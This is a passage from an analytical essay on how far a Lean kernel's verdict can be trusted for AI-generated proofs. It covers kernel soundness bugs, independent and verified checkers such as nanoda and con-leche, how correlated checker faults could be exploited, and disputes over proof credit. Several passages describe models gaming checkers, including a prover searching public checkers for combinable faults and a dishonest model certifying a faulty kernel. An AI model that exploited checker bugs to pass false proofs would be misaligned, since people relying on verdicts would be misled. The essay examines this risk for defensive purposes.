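Paulson's case against stored proofs is weaker. In 2014 the Rocq developer Tassi found a soundness bug by running `coqchk`, as `rocqchk` was then called, on the Mathematical Components library. Rocq's kernel had failed to store some universe constraints with the compiled files. According to Coq's list, somebody could exploit this bug by mistake. The list also marks 23 of the 49 fixed bugs as not affecting `coqchk`, mostly because the errors were in compiled or bytecode evaluation, which `coqchk` does not use. In September, after Paulson wrote his post, nanoda caught both exploits of the faulty cache.

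Storing complete proofs does not require a large kernel. Metamath stores them, and its verifiers can be tiny. Lean's kernel is large mainly because its designers chose a rich logic and its users want fast checking. If inductive types were moved out of the kernel, expressions that Lean now treats as equal by computation would probably need explicit proofs, which would make proof terms longer and slower to check. That may be too great a drawback for ordinary mathematics, but someone judging untrusted proofs might gladly accept it for a smaller kernel.

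### What the number of bugs shows

The number of known bugs is a poor measure of how safe a kernel is. If users have found five of the 10 bugs in one kernel and only one of the 50 in another, the second kernel will look safer by this measure even though it contains five times as many bugs.

The number of errors found in a system depends on how many people use it and how closely they read its code. Even some of Metamath's main verifiers, which implement very simple rules, have had soundness bugs that went unnoticed because few people studied the verifiers. Errors can also last for years in popular systems. One of Rocq's universe bugs, introduced in May 2006 and fixed in August 2019, would have been missing from a count of known bugs made in 2018.

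Developers also differ in which faults they count. Rocq's list includes bugs in library axioms, `Print Assumptions`, `coqchk` and compiled evaluation. In Lean, a mismatch between the compiler and the library can also make a false theorem provable, but only through native evaluation, so it doesn't count as a kernel bug. Systems with fewer features have fewer places for bugs, and a system looks worse if its developers publish every fault than if they keep no list.

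Between 22 July and 14 September, Lean's developers released fixes for nine definite or possible soundness bugs. These were found because people and models were searching harder, not because the kernel had suddenly become worse, and each fix made it safer. But the August clean-up had missed the September bugs, so a judge has little reason to assume that none remain.

The effort needed to find the next bug would be a more useful measure of a kernel's reliability. If several strong models searched a kernel for months and found nothing, that would be much better evidence of soundness than a short list of past errors. The strength of this evidence would still depend on how good the models were, because a judge needs the kernel to withstand the prover in question, which may be stronger than any model that searched it.

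### Whether any theorems were lost

Coq's list and Lean's release notes mention no established theorem that mathematicians had to abandon because of a kernel bug. The best-known abandoned result is the Collatz "disproof", which Gopinathan had reduced to a proof of False within three days. In a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog in October, after the Lean repairs, Hales still listed the four-colour theorem, the odd-order theorem and the Kepler conjecture among the results with formal proofs. The odd-order theorem was on Hales's list even though its proof uses the Mathematical Components library, where Tassi found the 2014 bug.

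Most exploits need unusual definitions that honest mathematicians have no reason to write, so older results are unlikely to depend on kernel errors. Developers can also recheck existing proofs after repairing the kernel.

The Xena Project describes two opposite reactions to claims that Lean has checked a proof, and considers both too simple. Some people treat the theorem as definitely correct, while others argue that the check means little because Lean has had a soundness bug and AIs exploit their rewards. Earlier theorems with formal proofs give only limited guidance on how much to trust such a check. Most also had written proofs that specialists had studied, so a kernel bug might have invalidated the formal proof without casting much doubt on the result. Alpöge released his November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as Lean code, so confidence in it depends much more on the kernels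 that accepted it.

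## Independent checkers and verified kernels

A judge who can't rule out a fault in one kernel can run the same proof through kernels written by other people, or use a kernel that has a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. The volunteers who examined the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did both.

### Lean's external checkers

An external checker reads an exported proof from a text file and checks it without using Lean's official kernel. The main one is nanoda, written in Rust by Chris Bailey, which does about half as much work as the official kernel to check Mathlib. In the Lean Kernel Arena discussion thread, Bailey explains that nanoda can use simpler data structures and memory management because it only checks proofs.

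Mario Carneiro wrote the proof checker Lean4Lean in Lean itself. He concedes that there are reasons not to use Lean for a truly independent checker, but Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so one can also prove the checker correct in Lean. He based the program directly on the official kernel's C++ code, so the Lean Kernel Arena warns that Lean4Lean probably shares some of that kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation".

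Joachim Breitner started the Arena in January 2026. It had five checkers in late February and 36 by late November, including ones written in Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The Arena tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 corner cases with no expected answer. The table gives the late November results for the five kernels that come with Lean.

| Kernel | Language | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs declined | Valid proofs accepted | Virtual CPU time for Mathlib |
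|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | 97 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 33.7 min |
| Nanoda | Rust | 97 | 0 | 0 | 148 | 16.0 min |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 97 | 0 | 0 | 143 | 40.3 min |
| Con-leche | Lean | 94 | 0 | 3 | 144 | 17.0 min |
| Con-ron | Rust | 94 | 0 | 3 | 144 | 9.6 min |

Declined tests include those that use a feature the checker does not support. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* explains that the site can't distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures, so nanoda's perfect score on invalid proofs may include some crashes. This makes no difference to a judge who treats anything other than acceptance as a rejection.

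Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted no invalid proof and the other nine accepted between one and six each. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes one of the nine as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but that checker accepted two invalid proofs.

Even a perfect score in November mainly shows that a checker no longer has the faults people already know about, because the tests are public and developers use them to find and repair faults in their checkers. As early as February, Breitner reported that writing the tests had exposed problems in both nanoda and Lean4Lean.

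Using more checkers also produces more false alarms. Lean4Lean rejected seven valid proofs, including a 1.5-gigabyte file named `navier-stokes-euler`. Con-leche and con-ron declined six others. Requiring all five kernels to accept a proof would have excluded 13 of the 150 valid ones. However, many of these tests are deliberately awkward, and all five kernels accept all of Mathlib.

### Why two checkers are not a thousand times safer than one

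Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one flawed proof in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both accept a given flawed proof with probability 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because some flawed proofs are harder to detect than others. Suppose one flawed proof in 1,000 involves a difficult feature of the logic. Each checker accepts half of these difficult proofs, and one in 2,000 of the rest. Each checker still accepts about one flawed proof in 1,000 overall:

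0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.001

But even if the checkers' mistakes on the difficult proofs are independent of each other, both accept a quarter of them:

0.001 × 0.5² + 0.999 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.00025

This is one in 4,000, or 250 times the rate if the checkers' errors were independent. More generally, let θ be the probability that a newly written checker accepts a particular flawed proof. The probability that two such checkers both accept a randomly chosen flawed proof is the average of θ², which equals the square of θ's average plus θ's variance. It is one in a million, the rate under independence, only if θ is the same for every flawed proof.

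The results in the Lean Kernel Arena show this clustering. At least one checker accepts 14 of the 97 invalid proofs, and more than one accepts seven of those. Of the seven, two are accepted by two checkers, four by three, and one by six. If each checker had made the same number of mistakes but on randomly chosen invalid proofs, more than one checker would have accepted about three of them, and the chance of six accepting the same one would have been less than one in 100,000. Judging by their names, five of the seven concern nested inductive types or the computation rules of recursors, which are among the hardest parts of a Lean kernel to write.

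Shared code explains some of this, but probably not all. Four of the nine fallible checkers seem to be two closely related pairs, `metalean-slow` with `metalean-fast` and `nanoclo` with `nanoclo-fortran`. Even if each pair counts as one checker, more than one checker still fails each of the seven tests. Developers are aware of the problem. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes its checker as "Not a nanoda fork". Kiota also derives each recursor's computation rules instead of trusting those in the exported file.

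Checkers with no code in common can still share mistakes, because developers who treat the official kernel as the standard may copy its errors. When Breitner set up the Arena, he had little to use as a specification except the official kernel. At that time nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions. Nobody could use this to prove False, but Breitner counted it as an error because the official kernel rejected such theorems, and Bailey added the missing check the same day.

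Common ancestry does not reliably predict which faults two checkers share. According to Lean's release notes, September's faulty test for propositions affected nanoda, which was written separately, but Lean4Lean, which derives from the official kernel, probably does not have the fault.

### When the prover searches

The one-in-a-million figure is also misleading if a prover keeps trying. A prover that submits a million flawed files, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of passing both checkers, has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

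A deliberate search can be far quicker. The checkers are public, so the prover can study them one at a time. If it takes about 1,000 attempts to find a fault in each, finding both takes about 2,000, not a million. The prover then has to exploit both faults in the same file. This is not always possible, but the false Collatz disproof exploited two faults this way. If faults can be combined like this, each extra checker adds to the prover's work instead of multiplying it.

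After the Collatz episode, de Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs. He also concluded that users need current versions of both programs. Independent checking does help, since a prover has to find a usable fault in every checker the judge runs, but it is less reassuring when strong models can search for those faults.

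A judge can make it harder for a prover to exploit a checker's bugs by using a checker that the prover could not test against, such as a private one or one written or repaired after the proof appeared. An exported proof, say of the Riemann hypothesis, is a fixed file, so future checkers can examine it too, and its author can't adapt it to them. This doesn't protect against mistakes that developers tend to make independently, because the new checker may contain them too.

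### Proving a checker correct

Testing a checker can reveal faults but can't show that none remain. A correctness proof covers every possible input, including files that a hostile prover designs. Developers of several proof assistants have worked on such proofs.

John Harrison, who created HOL Light, published an early verification of a proof-checking kernel in 2006. He modeled HOL Light's kernel inside HOL Light, gave each formula a meaning in terms of sets, and proved that the kernel's rules lead from true statements only to true ones. Because of Gödel's theorem, he could not prove the full logic consistent within that same logic. He instead proved one result for the logic without its axiom of infinity and another for the full logic, using an extra axiom that provides a larger universe of sets. His model left out the rules for making definitions, and the proofs did not cover the OCaml program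 itself.

Candle, a later version of HOL Light, closes both gaps. Its developers, including Ramana Kumar, who published the Collatz disproof, added the rules for definitions. They also used CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, to extend the proof down to the machine code the processor runs. The final theorem implies that any theorem Candle produces is true, provided a suitable set theory exists. The judge still has to trust the hardware and HOL4, the related proof assistant that checked the correctness proof. Candle also can't check Lean's proof terms, because it uses higher-order logic.

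MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq) does similar work for Rocq's more complicated type theory. Its developers wrote a type checker in Rocq and proved that it follows a formal description of Rocq's rules. They had to assume that computation in the theory always terminates, because termination implies that the theory is consistent, which Rocq can't prove about itself. They also assumed that the guard checker for recursive functions behaves properly, so the proof could not have ruled out the fault that researchers found in that checker in 2026.

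Lean4Lean was the corresponding project for Lean, and the Lean Language Reference describes it as "partially verified".

### Con-leche and con-ron

By July 2026, when people were finding bugs in Lean's kernel, Breitner and his colleagues had already encouraged people to write more checkers and had simplified parts of Lean's logic to make this easier. But Breitner writes that the real fix was always clearly checkers that come with a proof of correctness.

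The result was con-leche, the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and proved consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Anthropic's Claude models Fable and Opus wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's developers announced in October that con-leche now comes with Lean, and the volunteers used it to check the Riemann hypothesis proof the following month.

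An environment is the collection of definitions, axioms and theorems that a kernel has accepted. According to con-leche's correctness theorem, every environment that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, based on Carneiro's interpretation of Lean's types as sets. Consistency follows from the existence of this model by a short argument.

1. The model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each term of the type.
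2. False is a type with no members, so the model assigns it the empty set.
3. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the model would have to assign that proof a member of the empty set.
4. The empty set has no members, so con-leche never accepts a proof of False.

The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent. As with Lean's own logic, consistency is enough to trust a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof of the twin prime conjecture.

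This guarantee covers programming errors and also contradictions in Lean's rules, which running several correct kernels would not protect the judge from. Con-leche's theorem directly connects what the program accepts to a model, so it would protect the judge from such a contradiction unless the set theory were also inconsistent. It therefore supports two of the four premises, the soundness of the logic and the correctness of the kernel. It also applies to inductive types, which Lean4Lean's proof had yet to cover, since con-leche accepts all of Mathlib and Mathlib uses them everywhere.

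Con-leche executes about half as many instructions as the official kernel to check Mathlib, so a verified kernel need not be slow. Its main practical drawback is that it declines a few valid proofs.

The theorem is about the program that Breitner and Claude wrote in Lean, but the processor runs compiled code. That code relies on Lean's compiler, its memory management and its library for large numbers, none of which the theorem covers. The September memory fault was in this layer.

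To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron refines con-leche's checking algorithm. Roughly, this means con-ron accepts only what the algorithm would accept. De Moura argues that a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, so using both kernels gives strong protection.

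| What the judge still has to trust | Does running both kernels help? |
|---|---|
| The set theory is consistent | No |
| The correctness theorem means what its readers think | No |
| The correctness proof is valid | No, but other kernels can recheck it |
| The compiler, runtime and large-number library work | Yes, because the kernels use different ones |
| The program reads the exported file correctly | Only if the two kernels do not make the same mistake |
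| The processor and operating system work | Only if the judge uses different machines |

The entry about reading the file is easy to overlook. De Moura states the guarantee for environments, but the judge starts with a text file. If the program misreads the file, it may correctly check a different theorem. Snir Broshi similarly noted in the Lean Kernel Arena thread that a parser could change the meaning of a theorem and so could count as part of the judge's trusted code.

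The correctness theorem is a formal statement, so it could itself be misformalised. If its definition of a model were too weak, a faulty kernel might satisfy the theorem. Someone therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, but only once, however many proofs con-leche checks.

The verified kernels con-leche and con-ron use the same algorithm, so a hole in the correctness proof could affect both. Separately written checkers such as nanoda protect against that, while the verified kernels protect against mistakes that separate developers tend to share. Lean's `--paranoid` option runs both kinds of checker, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption instead of continuing and possibly giving a wrong answer.

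### Checking a kernel's proof with a kernel

The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. This looks circular, since con-leche was built because the official kernel might be wrong.

This circularity is less serious than it looks. With con-leche, the judge needs the official kernel to have been right about only one file, the correctness proof, rather than about every file that any prover will ever submit. That proof existed before the provers' later submissions, which can't change it.

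A bug in the official kernel does not by itself make con-leche wrong. Four things must go wrong for con-leche's checking algorithm to accept a false theorem.

1. The algorithm has a fault, so its correctness theorem is false.
2. The official kernel has a bug too.
3. The supposed correctness proof happens to use that bug, or its author used it deliberately.
4. The prover finds con-leche's fault and exploits it.

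The third condition is unlikely to hold for an honest proof, since exploiting the known kernel bugs requires unusual definitions. The condition is harder to dismiss when the author is an untrusted AI. Claude models wrote con-leche and its proof, and Levent Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. A dishonest model that knew of a bug in the official kernel could in principle have used the bug to certify a faulty checker, and a later model could have exploited the fault. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a judge who distrusts the prover should not assume that the checker's author was honest.

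Other kernels can recheck the correctness proof. The Arena's valid tests include a 669-megabyte export named `con-leche`, which presumably contains that proof. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept it, including nanoda, which shares neither the official kernel's code nor Lean's runtime. The other nine declined it, ran out of time or rejected it, but none of them comes with Lean. Con-leche also accepts the file. This is weak evidence on its own, because a faulty checker might approve its own false correctness proof, but a rejection would have been a useful warning.

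Researchers have rechecked a proof about HOL Light's kernel in a similar way. Rechecking still requires trusting some checker, but it lets the judge choose which one and lets a sceptic concentrate on a single file.

### A wager on the remaining risk

In September 2026 two researchers, Max and Thomas, announced on the online forum LessWrong that they had bet $256. Max, who has worked on formal methods for about eight years, wins if all of the following happen.

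- Within a year, someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining and discussing the proof on Zulip, the chat site that Lean's users share.
- Despite this attention, it takes at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed.

The flaw can be a subtle mistake in the formal statement, or a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

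Max's main reason is that he expects training on theorem proving to produce models that cheat, and expects them to become good enough to get a bogus proof past expert reviewers for a while.

Thomas, who works at the Mathlib Initiative writing and reviewing programs that extend Lean, agrees with much of this. He expects more soundness bugs and thinks some model will cheat. But he thinks experts can inspect a suspicious Lean proof in so many ways that a trick is unlikely to survive all of them for two days. For example, the bad definition in the Collatz file produced an error as soon as someone wrote it out as ordinary source code.

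The bet is therefore mostly about how quickly experts would notice a bad proof, so its outcome will be only a rough guide to how safe comparator is. If Thomas wins because experts expose a bogus proof within a day, comparator will still have accepted it, and the proof would have misled a weak judge with no experts to ask. Max could win because of a mistake in the formal statement even if every kernel worked correctly. The worst outcome for a judge would be a bogus proof that nobody ever exposes, and that would not count as a win for Max.

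The terms also do not specify which kernels comparator must run. Thomas had mentioned a verified Lean kernel as one thing that might prevent such a proof from appearing, and Lean's developers announced con-leche and con-ron the following month. If reviewers now run every kernel that comes with Lean, Max's best chance of winning is probably a subtly wrong statement.

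## What an accepted proof leaves unexplained

In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that when two players play many rounds of a quantum game at once, their chance of winning every round shrinks at a certain rate. He left open whether it shrinks exponentially, and in August 2026 OpenAI's Astra model proved that it does. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the proof was correct because it supposedly had a Lean formalisation, but expected to need time to digest it. He had a reason to believe the theorem before he understood why it was true, and a weak judge may never reach that understanding.

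This matters less to a judge who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, perhaps because a piece of software relies on it. But even this judge loses a second check on the statement by relying on the kernel alone. Anyone who followed the proof of the faulty twin prime statement would notice that it needs little beyond Euclid's theorem, and would suspect that the statement was wrong.

### Proof as a social process

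In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, looking for mistakes, retelling it, generalising it and using it elsewhere. Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, quotes their remark that only "a tiny fraction" of the theorems published each year are understood and believed by any sizable group of mathematicians.

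They were criticizing the formal verification of programs, which they did not expect to do for software what proofs do for mathematics. They added that real programs have complicated specifications and keep changing, so somebody would have to keep redoing the proofs.

This is convincing as an account of how mathematicians come to share an idea, but less so as a test of truth, since the same social process let Kempe's wrong proof of the four-colour conjecture stand for years. Writing a formal proof can also be a social process. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes how Terence Tao organised the formalisation of a theorem about sums of sets that he and three colleagues had proved in November 2023. A student divided the proof into 13 sections, Tao cut these into lemmas of about five lines, and volunteers in a Lean chat group claimed them one by one. In Tao's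 earlier online collaborations, a moderator had to check every contribution. Here Lean did the checking, so strangers could work together without having to trust each other's mathematics.

Four people already understood the argument in that project, an advantage that many AI proofs lack. Someone would have to find out how the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis work before dividing them up in the same way.

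### Proofs that nobody can survey

The four-colour conjecture became a theorem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them. *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) recounts how this made mathematicians question what they meant by proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, that is, to read through it and take it in, but nobody could survey this one. Anyone who accepted it relied on a report of what a machine had done, much as a physicist relies on an instrument, so Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rested partly on experiment.

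The same goes for every theorem that a judge accepts on a kernel's verdict. But a judge who relies on referees also depends on this kind of evidence: what some people reported after reading a long text. A kernel's check is much easier to repeat. Dozens of people rebuilt the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and checked it with several kernels, whereas few specialists would referee the same long paper twice.

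Georges Gonthier later formalised the four-colour proof in Coq, including the part that Appel and Haken had left to a computer. He found that formalising a proof also forces one to understand why it works. That benefit goes to whoever does the formalising, which in 2026 is usually a model. More thorough checking does not necessarily make a proof more illuminating. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, written more than twenty years after Appel and Haken's proof, discusses a newer proof but still describes the result as "not yet fully understood".

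### Understanding as the aim

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the Fields medalist William Thurston argued that the unease about Appel and Haken's proof came from people wanting to know why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about its correctness. He thought mathematicians' job was to produce that kind of human understanding. In an answer on MathOverflow, he wrote that even Fermat's Last Theorem matters mainly for the ideas it has led people to develop.

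In his essay, Thurston recalls that in the 1970s he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, but wrote them up in a style outsiders found hard to follow. Mathematicians began advising each other to stay out of the subject because he was "cleaning it out", although plenty of good questions remained. According to *The Industrialization of Noise*, Tao fears that undigested AI solutions will similarly discourage people from looking for more instructive ones. In September, Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields medallists signed a declaration that, as Gusev and Bernal Neira report, calls AI companies' use of open problems as benchmarks "detrimental to the science of mathematics". Peter Scholze, another medallist, is quoted in *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, an article from the IMA, a British mathematical society, as holding that the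 goal of research is human understanding.

None of this gives a judge a reason to doubt a verdict. Thurston was writing about what mathematicians should value, and a cryptographer who needs to know whether a code is secure may reasonably value something else. His argument is still a reason not to treat a problem as finished once a kernel has accepted a solution.

### Whether checking only moves the trust

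DeMillo and Lipton returned to their 1979 argument in November 2026, after OpenAI's October release. Their paper *The Industrialization of Noise* argues that automated checking hides the need for trust instead of removing it. They cite Ken Thompson, who explained in 1984 how a compiler could plant a flaw in a program whose source code looks clean, so reading a kernel's source is not enough to trust it. They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one false lemma enters a shared library and makes every later statement provable.

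They are right that trust moves, but a judge is better off trusting a few programs that people can study, attack and replace than a new argument every time. To get a false proof past kernels written in different languages, a compiler like Thompson's would have to plant matching flaws in all of them. The warning about libraries is harder to answer. A false lemma in a journal usually does limited damage because human readers don't set out to derive absurdities from it, but a prover rewarded for acceptance would. Rechecking the library with better kernels can expose such a lemma only if one of them rejects it.

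One of their predictions was that the definitions for truly interesting theorems would always need more repair, so formal provers would "always report *FAILED*". That prediction has already proved wrong, since the Riemann hypothesis passed its checks the same month.

Their better example is Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a solid by *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cubical cavity inside has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Euler had no concept that would exclude such solids, and mathematicians spent about a century working one out. A kernel given a definition of convex solids would have accepted a proof of the formula for them. It could also have rejected a careless proof for solids in general, but someone would still have had to ask what the exceptions had in common.

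DeMillo and Lipton also complain that a machine-verified proof conveys a single bit, "verified" or "not verified". A mathematician who wants to learn something gets little from that bit, but the limit is an advantage for a judge who fears manipulation, which is why Yudkowsky's hypothetical oracle outputs only one bit.

They end up asking for less than their title suggests. They accept machine verification as one ground for belief among several, and they don't want to ban Lean proofs. They challenge AI developers to choose one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the proof and answer questions from the audience. That would be a good test of whether anyone understands it.

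### A chip whose proofs nobody read

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project in which no human reviewed any proof. Jason Hickey used consumer AI subscriptions to direct five long-running agents. In five weeks, they produced a compiler, the software to run on it and a processor design, which he submitted for manufacture. Lean checked the mathematics, while Hickey spent his own time on statements, designs and decisions.

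The project is relevant to the 1979 complaint that programs change too often for verification to keep up, because redoing proofs after a change takes far less work when agents write them.

Hickey's agents also had to supply certificates, which restate a long specification in simpler terms. If *S* is the full specification and *S′* the simpler one, the kernel checks a proof that *S* implies *S′*. A reader who understands only *S′* can then rely on it without trusting the agent that wrote it. But *S′* can be much weaker than *S*, so the reader still has to judge whether it covers everything they need. For example, "the circuit produces eight bits of output" might follow from the specification of a multiplier without establishing that the circuit multiplies.

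The chip is a weaker example of machine-checked work than the software. In the design first submitted, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (one-bit storage elements) came from descriptions that Lean had checked. Agents wrote the hardware code for the rest. Hickey logged more than 250 errors caught during the mathematical work and no incorrect proofs that got through. But the second figure depends on his assumption that the kernel cannot accept a wrong proof, and people were finding bugs in the kernel that summer. He is also a specialist in formal methods and does not claim that others would get the same results.

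### Whose idea it was

A Lean file records which axioms and earlier theorems a proof uses, but not where its ideas came from. In August, the origin of one idea became the subject of a public complaint about OpenAI's ten results. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, praised the company's new bound on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. But he found that the second page of OpenAI's account of how the ideas came together presented a familiar step as the first innovation. The step applied the Mellin transform, a standard tool of analysis, to functions that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had introduced for such bounds. The same idea appears in a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, which OpenAI did not cite. A web search for the obvious terms had returned that paper first. By 16 August he had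 received no reply.

Miller infers that the model learned the idea from the paper. The similarity alone can't establish that, since a strong model might have rediscovered the step. OpenAI should have cited the paper either way.

Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports a related complaint about the proof that non-sofic groups exist (groups that simpler, finite groups cannot approximate in a certain way). OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade, but the key step of this proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The company corrected the announcement and promised small updates to the manuscript. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit, and he blamed the company's publicity.

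Missing citations do not affect the theorems, since Lean would accept the same files whatever they cited. But they make the theorems harder to understand, because the uncited papers often contain explanations of the ideas.

Other disputes are about who worked on what and when, which no examination of the proof could settle. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on closely related equations, says word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts to its coding agent.

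Mathematicians had tried to set rules before the August results appeared. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published in June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, has more than 2,600 signatories. It describes proof as valuable for both certainty and understanding. It asks authors to disclose their tools and to search for the sources of an AI's ideas, and it reserves credit and responsibility for humans. It also suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in machine-made proofs, with formal verification where appropriate.

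OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* accepts responsibility for the correctness of its results but holds that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would be misleading. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that most publishers refuse to list AI tools as authors because the tools cannot take responsibility for the work. The two sides agree that people must take responsibility for a proof but disagree about who gets the credit. A kernel makes it easier for people to take responsibility for correctness, but someone still has to read the literature.

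### Recovering an explanation

After an AI proves a theorem, another proof may still follow. In late October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a standard puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables, each involving three of them, and asks whether some choice of values meets them all. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis said that, for some fixed *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

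OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a Lean proof. Lance Fortnow had not verified it when he wrote *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) two days later, but he considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler follow-up proofs with weaker bounds, and Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an 18-page self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who describe the main ideas as their own and ChatGPT as "invaluable" for exploring definitions and approaches.

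People studying the result also worked out facts that the verdict did not include. The new running time is 2 to the power of a constant times *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*). The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero very slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, then for *n* = 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits, the exponent is *n* × 8/16, which is still half of *n*. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this design gain nothing on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. It also points out that the refutation disproves a second conjecture, which neither company's paper mentioned.

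Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show how to prove weaker versions of these results from an assumption that the new algorithms do not refute. The assumption is that no method solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power *n*^(1−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero.

Similar work has followed other AI results. Human mathematicians condensed Anthropic's August proof about the zeros of the zeta function, and an independent proof later reached the same bounds by a different method. MathWorld lists several new non-sofic groups and a strengthened version of one of the original arguments. In *Even more on AI and math*, one researcher thought it would be easier to prove a result again than to work through an AI's proof, which had a lot of new notation and gave little intuition. It helped to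 know already which way the problem would turn out.

These cases are encouraging, but they involve problems that experts already cared about. There may be hundreds of less prominent results that no one is ever willing to spend a month on. A judge who can't follow even the simpler proof has to take the experts' word that it explains anything, although its existence is some protection against a bad formal statement or a kernel bug.

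Models can help explain an accepted proof, and how much the judge must trust them depends on what they produce. If a model shortens a formal proof, the kernel can check the new version, so the judge doesn't have to trust the model. But the shortest version is often the least informative. For example, a single call to `grind` can replace the steps that show why "p and q" implies "q and p".

A prose explanation is easier to read than a formal proof but much harder to check. OpenAI published its model's account of how it found each of the August proofs. Miller called these accounts "scientifically crucial", and he also found the uncredited idea in them. A judge can ask for a formal version of each mathematical step in such an account and run the kernel on it, but the claim that a certain step was new, or was the one that mattered, has no formal version.
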